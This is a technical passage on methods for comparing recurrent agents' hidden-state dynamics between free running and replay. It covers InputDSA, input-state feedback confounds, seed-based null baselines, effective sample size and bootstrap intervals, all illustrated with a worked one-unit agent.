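These terms are the effects of a single input immediately, one step later, two steps later and so on. In the one-unit agent they are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. InputDSA finds the rotation C that minimises ‖C K_1 - K_2‖², then calculates two distances:

State distance = ‖C A_1 Cᵀ - A_2‖²

Input distance = ‖C B_1 - B_2‖²

For the one-unit agent, both distances between free running and foreign replay are zero. When the recordings come from the same network, researchers can leave out the rotation and compare A and B directly, since the units already correspond and a rotation could hide a real difference.

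InputDSA has to pair each state with the input that produces the next state. In the one-unit agent, h_t depends on h_(t-1) and o_t. If a program is off by one time step and pairs h_(t-1) with o_(t-1), the fit gives B = 0, because h_(t-1) already contains everything o_(t-1) contributes. InputDSA then reduces to plain DSA, and A is 0.3 in free running and 0.8 in replay with independent observations.

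**Tests on simulated systems.** Huang and colleagues built four nonlinear systems by combining two intrinsic operators with two input operators. Each system had 20 dimensions, of which they recorded only two, for 5,000 time steps. They ran each system four times with different random inputs and checked whether the distances grouped the 16 recordings correctly. The silhouette score is 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 when recordings are as far from their own group as from the nearest other one. These are the scores for one example set:

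| Method of fitting | Grouping by intrinsic operator | Grouping by input operator |
|---|---|---|
| Without the input, as in DSA | 0.60 | Not available |
| Ordinary regression on state and input | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace identification | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Subspace identification was also consistently best over 100 random seeds. Ordinary regression estimated the input operator B poorly because an input also affects the unrecorded dimensions, which later influence the recorded ones. Regression wrongly includes these delayed effects in B. Subspace identification first estimates the full state from past states and inputs.

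A researcher can record every unit of an artificial agent, so ordinary regression may be good enough. But recording only an LSTM's output, and not its internal memory, would recreate the problem of partial observation.

The scores probably understate how badly plain DSA would do when comparing free running with replay. Huang and colleagues drew all the inputs from the same type of smoothed noise, so the recordings did not differ systematically in their inputs. They also note that a silhouette score of 0.7 can correspond to perfectly separable groups, so 0.60 is not a complete failure.

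InputDSA was fairly robust to errors in the recorded input. Even when the errors were nearly as large as the input itself, its distances usually correlated above 0.75 with those computed from the true input. In networks trained to control a simulated arm, the state distances stayed close to the originals even when random numbers replaced the input.

That last result suggests that plain DSA would have ranked these networks in much the same way, because random numbers carry no information about the real input and the fit works almost as if it had no input. But in the one-unit agent, random inputs would give an intrinsic factor of 0.3 in free running and 0.8 in replay, which is the mistake InputDSA is meant to prevent.

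**One system under two conditions.** The experiment most like a comparison of two modes used recordings from rats that heard clicks from speakers on both sides and had to turn towards the side with more clicks. Huang and colleagues compared brain activity before and after each rat appeared to commit to a choice, and found that both operators changed. A measure of how strongly the clicks could drive the activity fell by a median of 48 per cent across four rats. The clicks did not depend on the rat's choice, so the input was more like a replay than free running.

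### Agents that track an odour

Huang and colleagues also used InputDSA on reinforcement-learning agents. They trained 15 recurrent agents to find the source of an odour in a simulated wind. At each step, an agent receives the local odour concentration and the wind direction relative to its heading, then chooses how sharply to turn and how fast to move. The researchers compared the five best agents, which succeeded in 20 to 65 per cent of 200 test episodes, with five that never succeeded.

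The best agents had similar input operators, which differed clearly from those of the failed agents. The intrinsic operators did not differ significantly between the groups. Inputs also affected more dimensions of the hidden state in the best agents. Huang and colleagues conclude that success in this task depends heavily on responding quickly to wind and odour. They compare the result to the opening of *Anna Karenina*, in that good solutions resemble one another more than bad ones do.

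Estimates for failed agents could also look varied because of the agents' behaviour alone. An agent that soon loses the odour plume receives an odour reading of zero for most of the episode. The recording then contains little information about how the network responds to odour, so the estimate of that part of B is unreliable. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs inputs that vary enough, and they checked the rat recordings for this.

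Replaying one odour and wind sequence through all ten agents would help test this explanation. The researcher could choose a sequence that covers the full range of odours and wind directions. If the failed agents still had varied input operators, the difference would have to come from the networks.

### Reservoir agents

*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (Mai and Clarke, 2026) applies the method to agents that use a reservoir, a recurrent network with fixed random connections. Training changes only the policy that reads the reservoir's state. The researchers selected 100 reservoirs with different connection patterns and trained each agent once on simulated walking and swimming tasks.

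Returns varied widely. In the Hopper task, for example, they ranged from 221 to 3,010. The structure of the reservoirs did not explain this variation. Across all 4,950 pairs, the rank correlation between the difference in structure and the difference in return was at most 0.012 in absolute value in each of three tasks. Mai and Clarke point out that one training run per reservoir is not enough to separate the effect of the reservoir from luck in training.

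They then compared the ten best reservoirs with the ten worst. The best had similar dynamics despite their different structures, while the dynamics of the worst varied more. Mai and Clarke think this confirms the *Anna Karenina* pattern. Their evidence is mainly patterns in the distance matrices, so it is weaker than the evidence from the odour task.

The fixed weights also make the result harder to explain, because training cannot have made the reservoirs themselves more alike. Either similar reservoirs happened to do well, or the estimated operators became similar because the agents behaved similarly. The second explanation is plausible because A and B are linear approximations of a nonlinear network, and the best approximation depends on which states the agent visits.

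Suppose the one-unit agent's update is h_t = tanh(0.8 h_(t-1) + o_t). When the sum in brackets is near 0, a small change in the old state changes the new state by 0.8 times as much. When the sum is near 1, tanh is flatter and the factor falls to about 0.34. The same network can therefore have different intrinsic operators in free running and replay if the two modes keep this sum in different ranges. Because the weights are frozen, a difference in A between modes cannot mean that the network has changed.

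Mai and Clarke's regression method and their ambiguous description of the timing add to the uncertainty. They used ordinary regression because subspace identification was unstable on their reservoirs and gave distances above a million. In their equation, the input s(t) produces the next state, but they also describe the state at time t as the one after the reservoir has processed s(t). If they paired states and inputs in the second way, the fit would contain the one-step error described above.

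### Why feedback makes the operators hard to separate

A regression needs the input to vary independently of the state to separate A from B, but in free running the input depends partly on the state. Huang and colleagues warn that the two operators can become impossible to separate when the input is a linear function of the state.

The one-unit agent without environmental noise is such a case. Its observation is o_t = -0.5 h_(t-1), so its state shrinks to 0.3 times its previous value at each step. Any pair of values with A - 0.5B = 0.3 fits the recording perfectly. This includes the true values, A = 0.8 and B = 1, but also A = 0.3 and B = 0, or A = 1.3 and B = 2. The pseudoinverse, a standard tool for such regressions, selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares, A = 0.24 and B = -0.12, which gives B the wrong sign.

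Noise in the environment solves the problem, provided the researcher records the observations exactly. If the recorded observations contain errors, the regression underestimates B and shifts part of the input's effect to A. Huang and colleagues derive the size of this bias for a system with one state and one input. Their formulas give these values for the one-unit agent:

| Recording | Variance of environmental noise | Variance of recording error | Estimated A | Estimated B |
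|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free running | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Free running | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Free running | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Foreign replay with observations of variance 1 | None | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The same recording error lowers the estimate of A in free running but not in foreign replay, where the observation is independent of the old state. A researcher who saw the estimate change from 0.55 to 0.80 might conclude that the intrinsic dynamics differ between modes. In the nearly deterministic environment, the free-running estimate is close to 0.3, the value from plain DSA.

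Published agents have this kind of feedback too. When an odour-tracking agent turns, the wind direction it senses changes by the same angle. The inputs to Mai and Clarke's agent include the previous action, which the policy computes from an earlier reservoir state. A fit is still possible if the feedback is nonlinear or partly random, but small errors matter more when the input varies less independently.

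For a simulated agent, researchers can reduce the errors by recording exactly what enters the recurrent layer, after any image processing or rescaling. They can also add random changes to the agent's actions during free running, so that the inputs vary more independently of the state. These changes should be small because they also affect the agent's behaviour.

Another option is to fit A and B on a varied foreign replay and test how well they predict the free-running states from the inputs the agent received. In the one-unit agent, this fit recovers the true values, which predict every free-running state exactly, with or without environmental noise. Fitting on the free-running episode and testing on the replay can fail badly. The values 0.24 and -0.12 fit the noise-free episode perfectly, but on the foreign replay their error variance is 2.13, compared with a state variance of 2.778.

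## Thousands of trained networks and repeated runs: seed variance as the null baseline

Each of the measures so far expresses the difference between free running and replay as a number, but that number means little on its own because two recordings of an unchanged agent also differ. How much they differ depends on the measure, its settings, the number of units and the amount of data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline".

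A fixed threshold can still accept false matches. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test on language models that accepted a linear map between two sets of internal states if its R² on new data, or the CKA between the sets, exceeded 0.5. The test accepted wrong maps in 12 of 20 null cases. CKA depends only on the two sets of states, so even a randomly rotated map can pass.

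The baseline also has to fit the question. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of one recording to break the pairing between states, then recompute the similarity to get the score that two unrelated recordings would get. Comparing free running with replay requires the score that two recordings would get if the mode made no difference. A CKA well above the shuffled baseline shows that the recordings are related, but replay may still have changed the states considerably.

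### Rollout seeds and training seeds

A rollout seed controls the randomness in the environment and in action sampling for one trained network. Free-running episodes that differ only in rollout seed are the null baseline for that network, against which we can test whether replay moves its states further than another free-running episode would. A training seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training data, so each one produces a different network. Repeating the comparison on several networks tests whether the effect of replay holds beyond a single network.

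A result can be clear in every trained network and still not generalise. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a score called the dependence gap for policies trained with two reward objectives, using three training seeds for each. The gap was statistically significant in every run against that run's own controls. But for the objective that rewarded accuracy, the three gaps were +0.046, -0.070 and +0.110, so the conclusion would have depended on which network the researchers trained. The average gap differed by only 0.056 between the two objectives.

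Apparent differences between networks can also come from variation between repeated runs. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained policies for a robot arm and tested them in blocks of ten episodes, using the same ten object placements in every block. When the same trained policy was tested in two blocks, the number of successes differed by 2 on average. For comparison, the number of heads in two sets of ten coin flips differs by about 1.8 on average. A gap of two successes between policies with different training seeds may therefore have nothing to do with training. Cowling measured success rates, but the same problem arises with hidden states.

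### How much trained networks differ

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks to study variation between training seeds. Solution degeneracy is their term for differences between networks that solve the same task about equally well. They used four tasks: remembering the last pulse on each of several channels (the flip-flop task), comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating a sine wave, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks from different random initial weights and stopped training once the error fell below a fixed threshold.

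They measured the variation at three levels:

- **Behaviour:** the standard deviation of the networks' errors when the trial, or the delay within it, was twice as long as in training.
- **Dynamics:** the average distance between pairs of networks under dynamical similarity analysis (DSA).
- **Weights:** the average distance between recurrent weight matrices, after reordering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible.

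| Factor increased | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Feature learning | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Network size | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Regularisation | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Feature learning is how much training reshapes a network's internal features, rather than leaving the network to rely on the random ones it started with. Networks with more feature learning had more similar dynamics, but their weights moved further from their starting values and ended up further from each other's. Their behaviour on long trials also varied more, which Huang and colleagues think may be due to overfitting. The regularisation used penalties that favoured sparse or low-rank weights.

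The experiments on network size held feature learning roughly constant, but in ordinary networks, adding units can weaken feature learning and make the dynamics more varied. A separate measure of static similarity between hidden states did not follow the same pattern as DSA, so each measure needs its own baseline.

Huang and colleagues also built a null baseline by randomly splitting each network's trajectories into two sets and computing the DSA distance between them. In the flip-flop task, the 95 per cent interval was 0.011 to 0.013 for the simplest version and 0.006 to 0.009 for the most complex one. For the simplest version of position tracking, it was 0.023 to 0.037. On average, these null values were about a tenth of the distances between networks.

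The two distances give a scale for judging a replay effect. If the null is 0.012 and networks differ by 0.12, a replay effect of 0.05 is well above the null but smaller than the effect of retraining from a new seed. The published intervals may be for the average over 50 networks. If so, the values for single networks spread about seven times as widely, and a single network's replay value should be compared with that wider range.

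These networks were not agents, and their outputs did not affect their inputs. The null therefore includes variation between trials but not variation from an agent's own choices, which would probably widen it. The training method may matter too. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) compared networks trained by PPO with networks trained by supervised learning on the same decision task. Quasi-periodic activity, which cycles without ever repeating exactly, was more common in the PPO networks.

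Changing the training seed can change a network's mechanism as well as the amount of variation. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 400 networks on each of three timing and memory tasks. To remember the size of a pulse during a delay, one network settled near a fixed point, while another with the same training settings followed a limit cycle. Both did well on the training trials, and their outputs differed only with larger pulses and longer delays. A foreign replay that goes beyond an agent's usual experience could likewise affect two such networks very differently.

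### Comparing the modes within each network

Since the units of different networks don't correspond, researchers should compare free running with replay within each network and then summarise the results across networks. Pooling the hidden states before making the comparison can erase the difference between free running and replay.

A mirror image of the one-unit agent has the update h_t = 0.8 h_(t-1) - o_t and the action +0.5 h_(t-1). Its hidden state always has the opposite sign, but it behaves exactly like the original. If a sensor fault adds 0.5 to every observation in a foreign replay, the average state rises by 2.5 in the original agent and falls by 2.5 in its mirror image. The average over the pooled states therefore doesn't change, but averaging the size of each network's shift gives 2.5.

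*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) applies the same principle to networks with different training histories. It computes a CKA-based difference within each pair of networks that share a seed, then resamples whole pairs 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty of the average difference.

### Online control and open-loop replay in a water channel

Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, compared online execution with replay and subtracted a baseline. Their agent controlled the rotation of a cylinder in flowing water, learning to increase drag in some runs and to reduce it in others. They recorded the agent's commands in an episode, then replayed them to the motor five times without the agent.

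This replay fixes the actions, whereas replaying an agent fixes its observations. Terpin and D'Andrea also measured physical responses, not hidden states. They recorded the motor's speed and the water's drag, then calculated the frequency spectrum of each signal's fluctuations. They compared these spectra using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical spectra and 1 bit for spectra that don't overlap.

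For each replay in turn, they averaged the spectra of the other four. They measured how far the online episode lay from that average and how far the held-out replay lay from it, and subtracted the second distance from the first. They did this at 60 checkpoints in each of three training runs per task. The table gives the averages:

| Task | Signal | Online episode to replays (bits) | Held-out replay to other replays (bits) | Difference, with 95% interval (bits) |
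|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase drag | Motor speed | 0.017 | 0.0158 | 0.0010 (-0.0248 to 0.0268) |
| Increase drag | Drag | 0.064 | 0.0217 | 0.0425 (0.0212 to 0.0638) |
| Reduce drag | Motor speed | 0.0196 | 0.0219 | -0.0024 (-0.0298 to 0.0251) |
| Reduce drag | Drag | 0.0610 | 0.0135 | 0.0475 (0.0416 to 0.0535) |

The replays nearly matched the average drag of the online episodes, but their fluctuations in drag differed from those of the online episodes by more than the replays differed from each other. The intervals assume normality, and they are based on only three training runs per task, which is too few to check that assumption.

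The motor figures show why the baseline matters. The divergence of 0.017 bits is about the same as that between two replays, so it is not evidence of a replay effect. Most of it came from isolated faulty readings. When Terpin and D'Andrea replaced these readings, 101 samples in over 2,000 episodes, all four motor divergences fell below 0.001 bits. The faults had occurred in both modes, so subtracting the baseline had already removed most of their effect.

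The spread among replays is a narrower test than the null baseline because it shows only whether the online episode resembles another run of the same commands. A second online episode would have different turbulence and commands, and its drag spectrum might also differ from the first by 0.06 bits.

A baseline made from repeated replays can fail for hidden states. The replays in the water channel vary because the flow is chaotic, but replaying one sequence five times through a deterministic network gives the same hidden states each time. The spread among those replays is zero, so any difference would exceed it. The baseline has to come from free-running episodes, and the replays have to use different recorded sequences.

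### How much information a recording contains

The effective sample size of a correlated recording is the number of independent samples that would estimate an average equally well.

Let v be the variance of the states and ρ_k the correlation between states k steps apart. Adding up the covariances of all pairs of states gives the variance of the average over n steps:

Var(average) = (v/n) × [1 + 2 × sum of (1 - k/n) ρ_k over k = 1 to n - 1]

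For n independent samples, the variance would be v/n, so the effective sample size is n divided by the bracket. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) applies this formula to fluid simulations after removing the early part of each run.

In the one-unit agent, ρ_k = ρ^k, where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring states. When n is large, the factor (1 - k/n) hardly matters, and the sum is ρ/(1 - ρ). The bracket becomes 1 + 2ρ/(1 - ρ) = (1 + ρ)/(1 - ρ), so

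effective sample size = n × (1 - ρ)/(1 + ρ)

For 1,000 steps, the effective sample size is 1,000 × 0.7/1.3 ≈ 538 in free running, where the lag-1 autocorrelation ρ is 0.3, and 1,000 × 0.2/1.8 ≈ 111 in foreign replay, where ρ is 0.8.

Ignoring the correlation between successive states can make noise look like a shift. Suppose the average state differs by 0.2 between a free-running recording and a replay, each 1,000 steps long. If all the states were independent, the standard deviation of this difference would be √(1.099/1,000 + 2.778/1,000) = 0.062, and 0.2 would be more than three standard deviations from zero. But correlation reduces the effective sample sizes to 538 and 111, so the standard deviation is √(1.099/538 + 2.778/111) = 0.16, and 0.2 is only about 1.2 standard deviations from zero.

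The effective sample size also depends on what the researcher estimates. For the variance of the one-unit agent's state, the relevant correlation is ρ², because squared states lose correlation faster. The 1,000 steps count as about 835 independent samples in free running and 220 in replay. For the correlation between two recordings, *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) gives figures that match the factor (1 + αβ)/(1 - αβ), where α and β are the correlations between neighbouring values in each series. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.8, the factor is 1.63, so 1,000 steps count as 613 independent samples.

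These formulas, like the method of keeping only widely spaced states, are unreliable for an agent that resets at the start of each episode or remembers a cue throughout it. Keeping each episode whole in the analysis avoids the need to estimate the correlations.

### The procedure for one network

The null baseline requires nothing beyond the recordings and the chosen measure:

1. Record 20 free-running episodes with different rollout seeds and 10 replays of different sequences. Use the same weights and the same number of steps throughout.
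2. Split the free-running episodes at random into two sets of ten, keeping each episode whole, and compute the measure between the sets. Repeat this for 999 random splits.
3. Compute the measure between the ten replays and ten randomly chosen free-running episodes. Repeat this with other choices and take the average.
4. Count the splits whose value is at least as large as the replay value. Add 1 to the count and divide by 1,000.

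The last step uses the rank formula that Gröger and colleagues apply to their shuffled baseline. If none of the splits reaches the replay value, the formula gives 0.001. This number shows where the replay value falls within the null, but it isn't an exact p-value because all the splits reuse the same 20 episodes. A permutation test on whole episodes is better for a formal test, but the splits have the advantage of containing no replayed states, so a large replay effect doesn't widen the null.

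For the one-unit agent, the measure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two sets' variances. It is 0 if the variances are equal. With 200 steps per episode, each set of ten episodes has 2,000 steps, equivalent to about 1,670 independent samples for estimating the variance. The logarithm of each estimated variance has a standard deviation of about √(2/1,670) = 0.035, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.049. About 95 per cent of the splits therefore give a value between -0.10 and 0.10. The replay value is ln(2.778/1.099) = 0.93, far outside that range.

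The null describes only how much free-running episodes vary, and replays may vary more. In the one-unit agent, the average state is zero in both modes, but the average over a set of replays fluctuates more because the replayed states have a larger variance and are more strongly correlated. The difference in averages between the modes would therefore fall outside the null's 95 per cent range about 45 per cent of the time, and a researcher might report a shift in the average state that doesn't exist. Resampling whole replay episodes as well gives an interval for the replay value.

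### From one network to several

The next step is to repeat the procedure on networks with different training seeds. Suppose training produces five versions of the one-unit agent that differ only in how strongly the action feeds back on the state. All of them have a variance of 2.778 in foreign replay:

| Feedback from the action | Free-running variance | Log of replay variance / free-running variance | 95% range of the null |
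|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 1.10 | 0.93 | ±0.10 |
| -0.4 | 1.19 | 0.85 | ±0.10 |
| -0.3 | 1.33 | 0.73 | ±0.11 |
| -0.2 | 1.56 | 0.58 | ±0.13 |
| +0.1 | 5.26 | -0.64 | ±0.27 |

Replay has a clear effect in all five networks, raising the variance in the first four and lowering it in the last. The average effect is 0.49, with a standard error of 0.29. With five networks, a 95 per cent t-interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side, from -0.31 to 1.29. These networks don't support the claim that replay generally raises the variance.

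An unsigned measure such as MMD would hide the disagreement among the five networks, because it is positive whether the states spread out or contract. An average MMD above the null shows that replay changes the states, but researchers need a signed measure to find out whether it changes them in the same direction in every network. MMD and similar distances are usually positive even between free-running sets, so researchers should subtract each network's average null value before averaging across networks.

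Pooling the episodes of all the networks would make the interval too narrow. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives a variance formula for this kind of nested data. For m networks with N episodes each, it reduces to

Var(average) = σ²_network/m + σ²_episode/(mN)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.01 between networks and 0.05 between episodes, and there are five networks with 100 episodes each. The standard error is 0.005. Treating the 500 episodes as independent would give 0.0023, less than half the true value. Running more episodes on the same five networks can't bring the standard error below 0.0045. Using ten networks with 50 episodes each, the same 500 episodes in total, would reduce it to 0.0039.

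A hierarchical bootstrap accounts for variation between networks and between episodes. It draws networks at random with replacement, draws episodes within each one, and recomputes the average, repeating the process thousands of times. Resampling only the episodes misses variation at higher levels, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns for computer-use agents tested on varied scenarios.

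The bootstrap is unreliable with few networks. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses 10,000 resamples of three training seeds and states that the coverage is only approximate. Three networks drawn with replacement can form only ten different combinations, regardless of the number of resamples. In the simulations of *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, bootstrap intervals for comparing algorithms became trustworthy only with about 100 seeds per algorithm and environment.

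Few studies of hidden states can train that many networks. With five or ten, researchers can plot every network's value and report a t-interval. They can also run a simple test using only the sign of each network's difference. If replay were equally likely to shift the value up or down, five networks would all shift in the same direction 6 per cent of the time, and six networks 3 per cent of the time.

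### Matching the recordings

The two halves of a free-running split have similar episode lengths, task phases and routes. Replays may differ from free-running episodes in any of these respects, so a replay value outside the null could reflect those differences.

Suppose a unit's activity is 0 in the corridor and 2 at the junction, in both free running and replay. The agent spends 20 per cent of its steps at the junction in free running and 50 per cent in replay. The unit's average activity is therefore 0.4 in free running and 1.0 in replay, although it responds to each place in the same way in both modes. The free-running splits all have an average near 0.4, so the null is narrow and the replay value lies far outside it. The difference between modes is zero when computed separately for the corridor and the junction.

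Researchers can match the recordings by cutting all episodes to the same length and drawing equal numbers of states from each phase and position. They should apply the same selection to the free-running splits, because the selection changes the amount of data and therefore the width of the null. For example, an MMD estimate that includes self-similarities is higher for small sets, so comparing a small, matched replay set with a null from large sets would produce a false effect.

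A free-running agent chooses which places to visit, so the unmatched value includes the effects of those choices. Matching removes some of these effects, though not necessarily all. Reporting both values shows how much of the difference comes from where the agent goes. If a replay visits places that the agent never reaches on its own, the states recorded there have no match, and researchers should report how many they excluded.

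A second free-running baseline can show whether the matching worked. The researcher selects the free-running episodes whose routes most resemble those in the replays and compares them with the remaining free-running episodes. If the divergence is as large as it was for the replays, the routes can account for the replay divergence.

### Several measures at once

A researcher who tries several measures is more likely to find one outside its null range by chance. With five independent measures and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 - 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Testing different kernel widths, layers and time steps adds more comparisons.

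One remedy is to name a primary measure in advance, as *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* does. Another is to repeat the selection when computing the null, as with the largest MMD over all time steps. Gröger and colleagues do this for the highest similarity over all pairs of layers. If the measures are on different scales, the researcher first ranks each measure's value among its own null values and records the most extreme rank, both for the replay and for every split. The replay's most extreme rank must then stand out from those of the splits.

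### When the null is too wide

If an agent's behaviour varies greatly between episodes, its null distribution may be wide enough to hide a real effect of replay. Suppose the agent turns left in ten free-running episodes and right in another ten, and a unit averages -3 after a left turn and 3 after a right turn. A random split into two sets of ten might put seven left turns in one set and three in the other. The sets would then average -1.2 and 1.2, a difference of 2.4. About 18 per cent of splits give a difference at least that large, so a replay that raised the unit's activity by 1 in every episode would go unnoticed.

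Splitting the left and right turns separately, so that each set gets five of each, leaves only the noise within each type of episode. The replays need the same balance. When the replay comes from another agent, it is better to group episodes by the cue than by the agent's own decision, as with phase labels. If there is no variable to group by, more episodes will also narrow the null, but more slowly.

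Dividing the replay value by the null value doesn't help, because the ratio also falls when the null widens. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), a study of neural representations across subjects, contains a similar case. As training put more weight on similarity between subjects, the gap between their measured agreement and its estimated ceiling narrowed by 0.057, even though agreement fell from 0.153 to 0.135, because the ceiling fell further. Similarly, if an agent's free-running episodes become more varied during training, the ratio can shrink while replay moves the states as far as before. Plotting the replay and null values separately at each checkpoint would show which had changed.
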